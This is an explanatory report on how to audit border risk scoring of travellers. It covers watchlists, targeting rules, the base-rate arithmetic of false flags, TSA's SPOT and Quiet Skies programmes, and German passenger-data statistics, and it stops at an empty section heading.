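# Auditing AI risk scoring of travellers at borders when true threats are rare and hidden

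## How travellers are listed, matched and scored

Traveller risk scoring uses data about a person to decide how closely border officers should check them. Airlines collect most of this data for their own business. Agencies have matched passengers against lists of names for decades, and the United States has used computers to target travellers since around 2000. Some agencies now add machine learning, meaning statistical models fitted to the records of past travellers. The people they most want to find, such as a passenger planning an attack, are extremely rare, and an agency seldom hears about the ones who got through. Auditors therefore have very few known cases with which to measure how often these systems are right.

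A flag is any output that singles out a traveller for further checks. It can come from a watchlist, a targeting rule or a risk score. A watchlist is a list of identified people or documents that border systems look for. A targeting rule is a fixed combination of travel or personal attributes that picks out people who are not on any list. It is called a pattern in German sources, a pre-determined criterion in EU law and a scenario by Canadian officials. A risk score is a number or rank that a model gives a traveller to guide further checks.

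### From booking to arrival

When a passenger books a flight from Frankfurt to New York, the airline opens a passenger name record (PNR). According to guidelines from the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), a PNR usually contains basic identity data, the itinerary, contact and payment details, the travel agent, check-in status, seat and baggage. At check-in, the airline also collects advance passenger information, which includes the passenger's full name, date of birth, nationality and travel document.

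PNR data follow no common standard and can contain errors, which carry into every later step. Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly*, a journalistic investigation of companies that sell passenger-profiling software, describes a Dutch activist who obtained his own records after a long campaign of information requests. The records included flights he had never taken and omitted some he had taken.

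The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US airport security agency, checks passengers before they board through a programme called Secure Flight. The airline sends TSA each passenger's name, sex and date of birth about three days before departure. TSA compares these details with the government's terrorist watchlist, then tells the airline to issue an ordinary boarding pass, mark the passenger for enhanced screening, or refuse to board them. Since 2010 the programme has also been able to pick out people who are not on any list.

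US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the ports of entry, makes its own assessment with the Automated Targeting System. The January 2017 *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both CBP and TSA, calls it a "decision support tool" that compares traveller information with law enforcement and intelligence data using "risk-based scenarios and assessments". Outside accounts since 2006 have described it more bluntly as a system that rates everyone who crosses the border. According to the law and policy forum Just Security, CBP and TSA base their rules on law enforcement data, classified intelligence and "patterns of suspicious activity". The rules cover risks ranging from contraband farm products to terrorism.

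The system draws on much more than booking data. Biometric Update's *CBP intelligence platform sits at intersection of border enforcement and domestic surveillance* describes a newer CBP tool that inherits its search functions. Depending on their permissions, users can call up border crossing histories, visa and immigration data, police records, pointers to biometric databases, and data from commercial brokers.

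Her flight also leaves the European Union, so Germany's Passenger Information Unit handles the same booking. Each EU country runs such a unit under a 2016 directive. According to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*, the unit compares PNR data with law enforcement databases and checks them against pre-determined criteria. It can then pass data to national authorities, Europol or other member states' units. It must mask the passenger's identity after six months and delete the data after five years. Under EU rules adopted in December 2024, airlines will send their data through one central router.

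The computer's output at this point is a technical match, meaning one that no human has yet reviewed. The best public description of the human review is in *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). CBSA's system compares passengers on all inbound flights with each scenario and automatically selects anyone who fits every parameter of at least one. A targeting officer then queries government databases and other sources, and decides whether the original concern has gone away (called "negation"), persists or has grown. If it persists, the officer may issue a "target", an instruction to colleagues at the airport to examine the passenger on arrival.

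But officers also pick passengers by hand. They choose a flight that they consider high-risk and read down the passenger list, guided by what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model". Of the 83 targets that the reviewers sampled from early 2021, 59 had started this way and 24 with an automated scenario. The sample may not reflect the whole programme, but an audit of the software alone would have missed much of the targeting. The reviewers also found the manual method harder to verify, because it left weaker records.

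Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers tend to go along with the machine. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, raised this concern about a newer Canadian tool in CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025). He expects officers to defer to the algorithm because of automation bias, the habit of favouring an automated suggestion over one's own knowledge. CBSA says the tool "does not replace officer judgement". An auditor can test these claims by counting how often officers overrule a flag, provided the agency records those decisions.

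When the passenger lands in New York, she may be sent to secondary inspection, where officers question or search flagged travellers more closely. She will probably not learn why. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) that random screening, a criminal record or an immigration violation can lead to the same treatment as a watchlist entry.

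What officers find in the travellers they choose to search helps determine whom they search later. Screening can yield new information on a person, which agencies then feed back into the watchlist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. In Canada, recent interdictions and seizures at ports of entry are among the main sources analysts use to build new scenarios.

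### The US terrorist watchlist and its subsets

The terrorist watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, holds names, dates of birth, fingerprints, photographs and other identifiers. The FBI-administered Threat Screening Center maintains it and makes the final decision on nominations from other agencies. The center does not publish the number of people listed, but the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023.

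Being "on the watchlist" can mean very different things. Most entries must meet a reasonable-suspicion standard, meaning the person is known or reasonably suspected to be engaged in terrorism, to have engaged in it, or to intend to. The table follows GAO's account of the criteria and effects for "US persons" (citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents).

| Subset | Who is in it | Examples of consequences |
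|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of a violent terrorist act that they are capable of carrying out | No boarding of any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening; possibly an air marshal on the flight |
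| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the Selectee List | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the No Fly or Selectee Lists | Permanent residents may be refused entry or naturalisation |
| Watchlist Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a link to someone who is known or suspected | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

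TSA receives the No Fly, Selectee and Expanded Selectee lists for passenger screening, while CBP screens at the border through a separate lookout system called TECS. The last row of the table covers people whom the government itself does not reasonably suspect of terrorism. An agency that reported every watchlist match as a detected terrorist would count them too.

### How each kind of flag goes wrong

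A watchlist flag can be wrong because the traveller is not the person in the entry or because the entry does not belong on the list. In the first case, the traveller may share a name or date of birth with a listed person. In the second, the match is perfect, but the underlying information turned out to be false, the suspect cut ties with the people who made them suspicious, or someone copied an innocent traveller's identifiers into a suspect's record. GAO lists all of these as ways in which people end up wrongly flagged. Fingerprints and face recognition help with mistaken identity but do not fix a bad entry, and they could make things worse for the person concerned, who will now match every time.

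Targeting rules seldom cause mistaken identity. A rule might flag passengers who bought a one-way ticket two days before departure and are travelling without luggage. (The example is invented; agencies keep real rules secret.) The passenger usually does fit the description, but so does somebody flying to a funeral. A rule can therefore work exactly as intended and still flag mostly innocent people, so an audit should examine the reasoning that led from past cases to the rule. NSIRA looked for that reasoning in the files of 12 Canadian scenarios and a sample of targets. CBSA could not consistently show an adequate justification for the indicators it used, some of which relate to age, sex or national origin. Some of the behavioural indicators did little to reduce the number of travellers who fit.

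A score fails when it ranks harmless travellers above dangerous ones. A watchlist or a rule may flag nobody on a given day, but a ranking always has a top one per cent. If the agency sends that one per cent to secondary inspection, it will search the same share of passengers whether or not any of them has done anything wrong. People choose the cutoff, and lowering it flags more guilty travellers and more innocent ones.

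Scores also depend on the model's training data. Bagheri objects in CP24 that a model can "pick up on biases in historical data" and apply them. If officers used to search one nationality more than others, the records will contain more offences by that nationality, and a model fitted to those records will tend to rank its members higher. A rule written from the same records can carry the same bias, although a reviewer can read the rule.

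### Which agencies document machine learning

In conference remarks carried by the podcast *Securing the Border*, Diane Sabatino, then acting head of CBP's Office of Field Operations, gave the clearest US statement when she spoke of using "machine learning in our targeting models". In an episode of *HSDF The Podcast*, CBP's deputy chief AI officer, Joshua Powell, said the agency had used AI for more than a decade and that machine-learning models were among its earliest applications.

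The official inventories count AI uses but give limited detail about them. DHS listed 238 AI uses for 2025, 83 of them at CBP, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The law enforcement entries include a "Passport Anomaly Model" and "Anomaly Detections", but these titles do not show whether the systems score travellers, flag suspect documents or do something else. DHS rated 35 of the 86 law enforcement uses as high-impact, meaning that their output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. High-impact uses must meet extra requirements, including testing before deployment and an appeal process.

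That classification matters, and the department can change it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that in a July 2026 update, CBP moved its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool out of the high-impact category without justification and erased the risk-management sections it had previously filled in. TSA's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, moved into the high-impact category, though DHS described an appeal process as not applicable to it. Just Security argued that in an earlier inventory, DHS seemed to treat a tool as having no impact on rights as long as a human reviewed its output. By that standard, almost no traveller score would count as affecting rights, because an officer nearly always reviews the score before a search.

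Performance figures are even scarcer. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, which is also about an earlier edition of the inventory, reported that contractors had supplied the vast majority of the tools and that only 16 per cent of the entries for those tools gave any information on performance metrics.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains that CBSA once gave individual air passengers a risk value based on their own data and travel patterns, and later replaced that method with scenarios. CBSA has since introduced a score at the land border, the Traveller Compliance Indicator, which has been piloted at six crossings since 2023, with full roll-out planned by late 2027. *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025) reports that the indicator gives people entering Canada a "compliance score", and Moving2Canada adds that the agency built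 it on five years of traveller data. CBSA's spokesman instead called it "a real-time summary of available data". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because producing a score involves weighing the data, which a summary would leave to the officer.

According to a privacy assessment by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), data scientists at its National Targeting Centre work on risk algorithms and predictive models to better assess arriving passengers. In its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan*, CBSA also promises a new system for highway and ferry crossings with analytics "to assist officers in decision-making". The federal government has opened a public list of its AI systems, which its *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents as a step towards public trust.

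European sources are thinner. The EU directive refers to pre-determined criteria, and the EU Court of Justice upheld it in 2022 only on a strict reading that leaves little room for self-learning models. In Britain, the Home Office's Cerberus project is meant to identify unknown threats at the border. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) describes it as part of a move towards predictive enforcement and criticises the "near total secrecy", with officials citing national security to refuse information requests. The campaign group opposes these systems, so its criticism is unsurprising, but any British audit would still have to deal with the refusals.

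Executives of Travizory, a Swiss start-up, told Lighthouse Reports that their software flags people who resemble known offenders and people with unusual behaviour patterns. The company's chief data scientist called the algorithms "black boxes" and said that how the software decides is "kind of a mystery". SITA, another supplier, wants traveller data to show "what people are doing, not just who they are". None of these remarks is evidence that the products work. Unusual behaviour is also an odd thing to search for if the aim is to find criminals, because most unusual travellers are not criminals and a careful smuggler has every reason to look ordinary.

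### Rare targets and the arithmetic of false flags

The target condition is what a system should detect, such as carrying drugs or planning an attack. Ground truth is whether that condition holds for a given traveller, and the base rate is the share of all travellers for whom it holds. Comparing ground truth with the system's output sorts travellers into four groups, and the remaining measures are ratios between these groups.

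Suppose that 100 million people travel in a year and that 10 of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that the system is very good, flagging 90 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Target condition holds (10 people) | Target condition does not hold (99,999,990 people) | Across the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9 true flags | About 100,000 false flags | Precision, the share of flagged travellers who have the condition: 9 ÷ 100,009, or about 0.009% |
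| **Not flagged** | 1 miss | About 99.9 million people rightly left alone | |
| **Down the column** | Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the system flags: 9 ÷ 10, or 90% | False-positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the system flags: 0.1% | Base rate: 10 ÷ 100 million, or 1 in 10 million |

Nine true flags sit among about 100,000 false ones. For every attacker the system finds, it also flags some 11,000 people who are planning nothing. The general formula is

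precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When the base rate is tiny, false flags far outnumber true ones, and precision is roughly the base rate multiplied by sensitivity and divided by the false-positive rate. Perfect sensitivity would add just one true flag. To make even half the flags correct, the agency would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11 million.

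The imagined system still provides useful information, because a flagged traveller is about 900 times as likely as the average traveller to be an attacker. If a quick database check could clear 99 per cent of the false flags without clearing any attackers, officers would be left with about 1,000 innocent people and 9 attackers, and an agency might well think those interviews worthwhile. The workload can also look manageable to the agency even when nearly every flag is wrong. CBSA received data on 33.9 million inbound travellers in 2019–20, and its air targeting programme had 92 full-time positions when NSIRA reviewed it. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent (a made-up figure for Canada) would produce about 93 false flags a day, or about one for each position.

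Overall accuracy, the share of all travellers whom the system classifies correctly, is worthless here. The imagined system scores 99.9 per cent, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99.99999 per cent and would miss every threat.

Precision also depends heavily on the target condition. If a system with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate looked for drug couriers, and there were 10,000 of them, it would produce 9,000 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Precision would rise to about 8 per cent, though the system would be no better at telling people apart. This is one reason an agency can report a much higher success rate than the attack example would allow without having a better system. CBSA aims for at least 18 per cent of examined traveller targets to lead to "a result", but its targeting covers contraband and illicit migration as well as national security.

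The example also assumes that the agency knows there were 10 attackers, which a real agency would not. It has no figures for the bottom row of the table, since officers do not normally examine people whom nothing has flagged. It cannot distinguish the one attacker who got through from the 99.9 million others who were not flagged, unless he later does something that reveals him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people whom earlier decisions selected for checking. Without the bottom row, nobody can calculate sensitivity, and the base rate is a guess.

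Officers have looked at some of the people in the top row, which should make it easier to assess, but what the government holds on them is often secret. US policy is generally neither to confirm nor to deny that a person is on the watchlist, on the ground that disclosure could expose sources and methods. The public version of NSIRA's review omits even the number of scenarios active on the day the reviewers sampled. Full access would not settle every case either. A kilogram of cocaine in a suitcase shows that someone was carrying drugs, but an intention leaves no such physical evidence. If officers question the passenger from Frankfurt for two hours, find nothing and let her go, they still do not know whether the flag was wrong.

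## Deciding what counts as a correct flag

Whether a flag on a passenger was wrong depends on what the agency suspected. Searching her bags could largely settle whether she was smuggling, but not whether she was planning an attack. If the agency never wrote down what it suspected, it can later choose whichever suspicion makes the flag look better, and an auditor will have little basis for objecting.

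### The target, the population and the time window

Before looking at any results, an auditor should therefore write down the target condition, the population and the time window.

The target condition needs to be specific enough that two people reading the same file would agree on whether the traveller meets it. "Carrying a forged passport" is specific enough, but "high-risk traveller" is not, because it only repeats the system's verdict on the person.

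The wording of the target condition can decide whether a case counts as a miss. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) traced the travel of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through airports with a TSA programme to spot suspicious behaviour, on at least 23 occasions in total. One flew out of Minneapolis in December 2007 to join terrorists in Somalia, and another left Newark in August 2008 for terrorist training in Pakistan. Both were true cases if the target condition is involvement in terrorism, but probably not if it is an intention to attack the flight, because they needed to reach their destinations.

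An audit's denominator can be every passenger, every flagged passenger, or only the flagged passengers whom officers examined, and each choice gives a different percentage. The auditor must also decide whether to count people or journeys. If someone who shares a suspect's name crosses the border every week and is wrongly flagged each time, that is one wrong flag a year when counting people and 52 when counting journeys.

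The time window matters because some outcomes take years. Officers know within minutes whether a suitcase contains cocaine, but a conviction may come long after the flight. If an auditor counts convictions to date, flags from 2020 will tend to look more accurate than flags from 2025 because the courts have had longer to hear the cases. The outcome also has to concern something that was true when the system raised the flag. If a man triggers a flag in 2015 and joins a plot in 2019, his conviction for the plot does not make the 2015 flag correct.

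Deciding in advance what counts as a correct flag guards against hindsight. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes a 2008 review of behaviour detection by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. The reviewers objected that people running such programmes would find someone guilty of something and only then decide that guilt had caused the odd behaviour. They also objected to studies that treated catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists.

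### From technical match to confirmed threat

A flag can lead to a series of recorded events, most of them rarer than the one before. The table follows an invented group of 10,000 flagged travellers.

| Outcome | Travellers | Measured precision | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical match | 10,000 | 100% | The data fit a list entry, a rule or a score cutoff |
| Confirmed identity | 7,000 | 70% | The traveller really is the person, or fits the description, in the system |
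| Referral | 4,000 | 40% | An officer thought a closer check worthwhile |
| Refusal or seizure | 300 | 3% | Officers found grounds to turn the traveller away or take goods |
| Arrest | 120 | 1.2% | Police suspected an offence, perhaps an unrelated one |
| Charge | 60 | 0.6% | A prosecutor thought the case worth taking to court |
| Conviction | 40 | 0.4% | A court found the traveller guilty of that offence |
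| Confirmed threat | 1 | 0.01% | Investigators established the conduct that the system is meant to detect |

The travellers and the system are the same in every row, yet measured precision ranges from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent. A press officer could truthfully announce that the agency had "confirmed" 70 per cent of its matches, or that the system had led to 120 arrests, but the public could not learn from either statement how often the system finds the people it is meant to find.

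Every outcome above the bottom row is at best a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for ground truth. Matches, identity checks and referrals are poor proxies because they mostly record what the agency did. Referrals are human decisions, but they rarely confirm a flag independently because the officer has usually seen it first.

Cases do not always move through the chain in order, either. An airline can refuse to board someone who is never arrested, and intelligence may establish a threat that prosecutors cannot take to court. A conviction for drug possession is solid evidence of that offence but almost no evidence about aviation terrorism. Counting only the most serious outcomes can also leave too few cases for statistical comparison. An auditor can start to compare targeting rules with 300 seizures, but not with a single confirmed threat. It is probably sensible to name one main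 outcome in advance and publish the counts for all the others alongside it.

### A watchlist entry is a record of suspicion

Because confirmed attackers are so rare, an agency building a risk score might count the travellers on the watchlist as the correct flags. It would train a model on some of them, hold the rest back, and then check whether the model ranked the held-back people near the top.

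Suppose a model ranked 90 per cent of the people on a terrorist watchlist in the top one per cent of all travellers. The model would then be very good at predicting whom officials put on the list. But officials list most people on reasonable suspicion, and some merely for a link to a suspect, so the result would not show that the model can find terrorists.

The model would score 90 per cent whether every person on the list were a terrorist or none were, as long as the travel records and the list stayed the same. The score therefore cannot measure whether the suspicions are true.

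Such a test also counts a high rank as a success when the person is innocent but has a bad entry, and as a false flag when the person is dangerous but nobody suspects them. A model would therefore score worse for finding the people the agency was missing.

The list plausibly contains a higher proportion of terrorists than the general public does, so resembling a listed person may be some evidence of a threat. How strong that evidence is depends on how many entries are correct and on whether the model has learned what makes people dangerous or only what brings them to official attention. Seizures from listed travellers cannot be used to settle either point, because officers search those travellers more often. The list is a proper reference for the narrower question of whether matching software recognises listed people when they book flights.

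### SPOT and the meaning of an arrest

TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) program is an unusually well-documented case of an agency choosing proxy outcomes. TSA began testing it in 2003 and began rolling it out nationally in late 2006. By 2012, about 3,000 officers worked on it at 176 airports, and it had cost about $900 million since 2007.

Officers had about 30 seconds to watch each passenger in the security queue and added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. SPOT was therefore a risk score that officers worked out in their heads. A passenger whose points passed a threshold went to "referral screening", a search and an informal conversation lasting 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger gained enough further points or if they found something like a forged document.

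Official descriptions of what SPOT was meant to detect varied. In its reply to GAO's 2010 draft, TSA wrote that it had deployed SPOT against people with "potentially hostile intent" who might board a plane and cause harm. Its 2012 strategic plan gave the aim as finding people who intended harm or had connections to terrorist networks. In 2013 DHS told GAO that the programme looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress and did not specifically try to identify terrorists, a definition under which a passenger who is terrified of flying is a correct flag.

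GAO's two audits give the following counts.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to referral screening | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 (9.3%) | About 8,700 (14%) |
| Arrested | 1,083 (0.7%) | 365 (0.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all passengers sent to referral screening. As shares of police referrals, the arrest rates would look much better, at 7.6 and 4 per cent.

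GAO found that 427 of the 1,083 arrests in the earlier period were for being in the country illegally, 209 for outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. TSA identified no direct link to terrorism or to a threat against aviation in any of them. SPOT's precision was at least 0.7 per cent if the target condition is "has committed some offence", but it had no known true flags if the condition is "threatens aviation", although the police did not always tell TSA how a case ended.

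GAO's main complaint in 2010 was that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before establishing that it worked. TSA also lacked measures of whether the programme met its purpose. One official cited staffing levels as a performance metric, reasoning that more officers meant more security. DHS generally agreed with the recommendations. TSA said it had acted to address threats that existing security layers might miss, and that nobody had rigorously validated any other large screening programme of this kind. It also pointed out that deterrence is hard to measure.

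### The 2011 validation study

DHS had already hired a contractor to test SPOT. The study, published in April 2011, defined a high-risk passenger by four outcome measures: possession of fraudulent documents, possession of serious prohibited or illegal items, arrest, or any combination of these. In its *Answers to Questions from House Hearing on Behavioral Science and Security*, TSA likewise described high-risk travellers in terms of items and arrests, neither of which is the same as an intention to harm an aircraft.

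The central comparison took place at 43 airports between December 2009 and October 2010. Officers screened 23,265 passengers picked using SPOT and 71,589 whom they were supposed to pick at random, by taking the first person to cross a marker at the entrance to the queue. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measure. A DHS official gave Congress a figure of nine times. These ratios do not measure precision by themselves. If random selection identified one high-risk passenger in every 10,000 screened, a method nine times as likely to identify one would still find fewer than one in 1,000.

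The comparison with random selection was a good idea, and few agencies have tried it. GAO obtained the data, reran parts of the analysis and concluded that the results could not demonstrate that SPOT worked. The most serious flaw affected the arrest figures. Passengers picked using SPOT entered referral screening with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while randomly chosen passengers started at or near zero, yet both groups faced the same threshold for a call to the police. The same nervous answer could therefore lead to a police call for a SPOT passenger but not for a randomly chosen one, and only passengers who met the police could be arrested.

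In a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 passengers in each group have an outstanding warrant, and that officers call the police for 14 per cent of the SPOT group and 1 per cent of the random group, regardless of who has a warrant. If the police check everyone they meet, then for every 10,000 passengers they will arrest about 14 in the SPOT group and one in the random group. SPOT will appear 14 times better at finding wanted people, although they are equally common in both groups.

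The reasons for the real arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as warrants, public intoxication and disorderly conduct. According to GAO, the study reported that without the arrest measure, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" than random selection to find such documents and items. That is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at four times, and the public version of the audit omits the detailed findings because they were deemed sensitive.

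There were other problems:

- Local TSA officials volunteered their airports, and managers chose the checkpoints and hours. The results cannot speak for all SPOT airports.
- Officers collected 61 per cent of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33 per cent of the SPOT sample. Summer passengers may differ from winter ones.
- Officers knew how each passenger had come to them and may have searched the random group less carefully.
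- Some officers ignored the marker. At one airport they called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger.

Although some flaws favoured SPOT, another may have made its advantage look smaller. Some airports left potentially lower-risk passengers out of the random group, which would tend to raise that group's hit rate.

The study also examined 247,630 past referrals to see which behaviours were associated with the high-risk outcomes, and reported that 14 of 41 indicators were. GAO repeated the analysis on the full sample and found 18 with a positive association, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. (An indicator could appear in both counts because there were several outcomes.) GAO considered the underlying database too unreliable to support either result. In addition, everyone in the data had already been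 selected by SPOT. A passenger who showed one sign strongly needed fewer others to reach the threshold, and this alone can make useful signs appear unrelated to risk or even indicative of lower risk.

DHS rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation to limit funding until it had scientific evidence. It replied that the study's flaws were too small to overturn its conclusion, that GAO's own statistics were misleading, and that an expert panel had agreed SPOT was substantially better than random screening. The appeal to the panel is weak because its members met for one day to evaluate the study and did not receive the data or the full final report, which several felt hampered their work. When following up its 2010 recommendations, GAO also recorded that DHS itself had called the study an initial step that was not designed to fully validate behaviour detection.

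DHS had a better argument about the academic research. GAO had relied partly on reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. DHS objected that most of the studies involved trivial lies in laboratories. GAO answered that some covered serious situations, including a police interview with an accused murderer. A sound trial at airports would have made much of this dispute unnecessary.

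TSA had cut its list to 36 indicators by the time of GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), which found no valid evidence for 28 of them. TSA had cited 178 sources in support, and GAO accepted three of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. In a wider review the same year, GAO found that TSA had effectiveness data for passenger prescreening, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behaviour detection or air marshals.

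### Quiet Skies and the missing measures

The gap in the air marshal data mattered for Quiet Skies, which sent marshals to watch particular passengers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*, TSA set up the programme in 2012 to give enhanced screening to people unknown to the agency who might present an elevated risk. In 2018 TSA added observation in airports and on flights. According to HSToday, press reports that year described the targets as passengers in no terrorist database. The Points Guy lists some of what marshals noted, including whether a passenger stared, touched their face or went to the bathroom. Such notes record more behaviour but cannot confirm that the original flag was right.

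In November 2020 the DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that TSA had not properly planned, implemented or managed Quiet Skies. It had not developed performance goals and measures that could show whether the programme was effective, and the Senate Commerce Committee notes that both recommendations addressed this problem. AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds* reports that some passengers also stayed under observation after TSA no longer considered them a risk. TSA accepted some recommendations but denied that it had failed to follow its own guidelines.

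The Points Guy also reports that the Inspector General found only one case of a passenger being denied travel across fiscal years 2015 to 2019. Refusal was a poor outcome measure for Quiet Skies, because the programme existed to search and watch people who would then fly.

DHS Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, the department said the programme "has failed to stop a single terrorist attack", cost $200 million a year, and served to target political opponents and benefit allies. The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote that the department's evidence confirmed its concerns about "systematic politicization", but in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), Bennie Thompson said that Noem was lying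 about this. To settle that dispute, an auditor would need the records of who entered the programme, who received an exemption, and on whose orders, rather than a count of outcomes.

The claim that Quiet Skies stopped no attacks is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The count would be zero if several attackers had boarded unnoticed, but also if none had tried to board during those years. In the first case the programme failed badly, while in the second even the best system imaginable would have stopped no one. TSA could not easily defend the programme with evidence, because it had never built the measures that might have provided it. *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program* (Bielby, 2025) reports that TSA continues its other vetting of security threats, so the problem remains after the end of Quiet Skies.

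### A test for proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is usable if officers record it for everyone they check, if it is independent of the score, and if it relates to the system's stated purpose.

Recording outcomes for everyone means writing down searches that found nothing as well as those that succeeded, and keeping "nothing found" separate from "outcome unknown". TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned how other agencies' investigations of SPOT referrals had ended. Counting those unknown outcomes as negative may understate precision, and dropping them may distort it in either direction. Even complete records cover only the people officers checked, so the selective labels problem remains.

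Independence means that the score must not affect how hard officers look or whether an event is recorded. In the SPOT study, arrests were not independent of the score because a passenger's points helped decide whether they met the police. To fix this, GAO suggested calling the police for flagged and randomly selected passengers only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item. One member of the expert panel proposed that some officers select the passengers and others screen them. Ideally the screeners would not know which passengers had been flagged.

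The link between a proxy and the purpose of screening is the hardest to establish. According to White House budget office guidance cited by GAO, a proxy should correlate with better security, and the agency should be able to demonstrate the connection, for instance through modelling. TSA told GAO that passengers often carry prohibited items by accident, which makes such items doubtful evidence of hostile intent. In its 2012 metrics plan, TSA proposed measuring how SPOT's high-risk outcomes related to "actual terrorists/mal-intent", and scored the existing data on that question zero for validity, reliability and frequency.

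With so few known attackers, an agency may never be able to show that connection. It can still count forged passports if it reports the result as a measure of how well the system finds forged passports.

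## Reading the hit figures that agencies publish

Few agencies publish enough data for an outsider to trace a flag from the computer match to the airport gate. Germany is an exception, largely because Left Party members of parliament keep asking the government for the figures. The government's replies cover the Passenger Information Unit, part of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA).

### From 176.9 million passengers to 1,556 arrests

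The latest reply, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), is the federal government's account of how it processed passenger data in 2025. Database matches produced 242,427 cases that year, and matches with patterns (targeting rules) produced another 4,615. Staff at the unit reviewed all of them and passed 100,406 on, mainly to the Federal Police and customs. Officers then carried out 12,819 measures on people they met at the airport and identified as the subject of a police alert.

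| Stage | Number in 2025 | Share of the row above | Share of passengers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers counted | 176,893,553 | | 100% |
| Cases from automatic matching | 247,042 | 0.14% | 1 in 716 |
| Cases passed on after review | 100,406 | 40.6% | 1 in 1,762 |
| Measures on wanted people whom officers met | 12,819 | 12.8% | 1 in 13,799 |
| Arrests | 1,556 | 12.1% | 1 in 113,685 |

The 0.14 per cent figure measures how much work the computer creates for the reviewers, not whether its matches are right.

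The 40.6 per cent is closer to a measure of precision, if the target condition is "this booking belongs to the person or document in the alert". But it records the opinion of staff who check booking data and have not seen the passenger. It is unclear whether any of the 100,406 cases began with a pattern. Earlier replies describe the cases passed on as searches for persons and documents, which suggests that none did. Leaving pattern cases out of the denominator would raise the share only to 41.4 per cent, because there are so few.

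The next ratio, 12.8 per cent, divides people by referrals of both people and objects, so it is not the poor success rate it appears to be. Of the referrals in 2025, 76,204 concerned objects, such as passports reported stolen. The government has no evaluation of what officers did about them. An object match could mean an impostor with a stolen passport, or an owner who found the passport and forgot to tell the police, and the two cases cannot be told apart in the published figures.

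If each object referral is one case, about 24,200 referrals about people remain, and the 12,819 measures equal 53 per cent of those. This figure is rough because staff can forward up to five matches in one case and one traveller can have several alerts. The other 47 per cent were not necessarily mistakes. The Left Party points out that the system also holds data on people who booked a flight but never took it, and officers could not have met them.

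The last ratio, 12.1 per cent, depends mostly on what the police had asked for. The 12,819 measures break down as follows:

| What the alert asked officers to do | Measures in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Carry out a targeted open check | 5,408 |
| Establish the person's whereabouts | 2,848 |
| Observe or check the person discreetly | 2,549 |
| Arrest the person | 1,556 |
| Refuse entry | 458 |

When an alert asks for a discreet check, officers are supposed to let the traveller go without revealing the check, so an arrest could spoil the operation. A higher share of arrests would therefore not mean that the matching had improved.

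The most striking figure, about one arrest per 114,000 passengers, is probably the least informative. Very few passengers are wanted for arrest, so the rate would be tiny even if the system found all of them. None of the figures shows how many wanted people the system missed.

### The predictive part has no published outcomes

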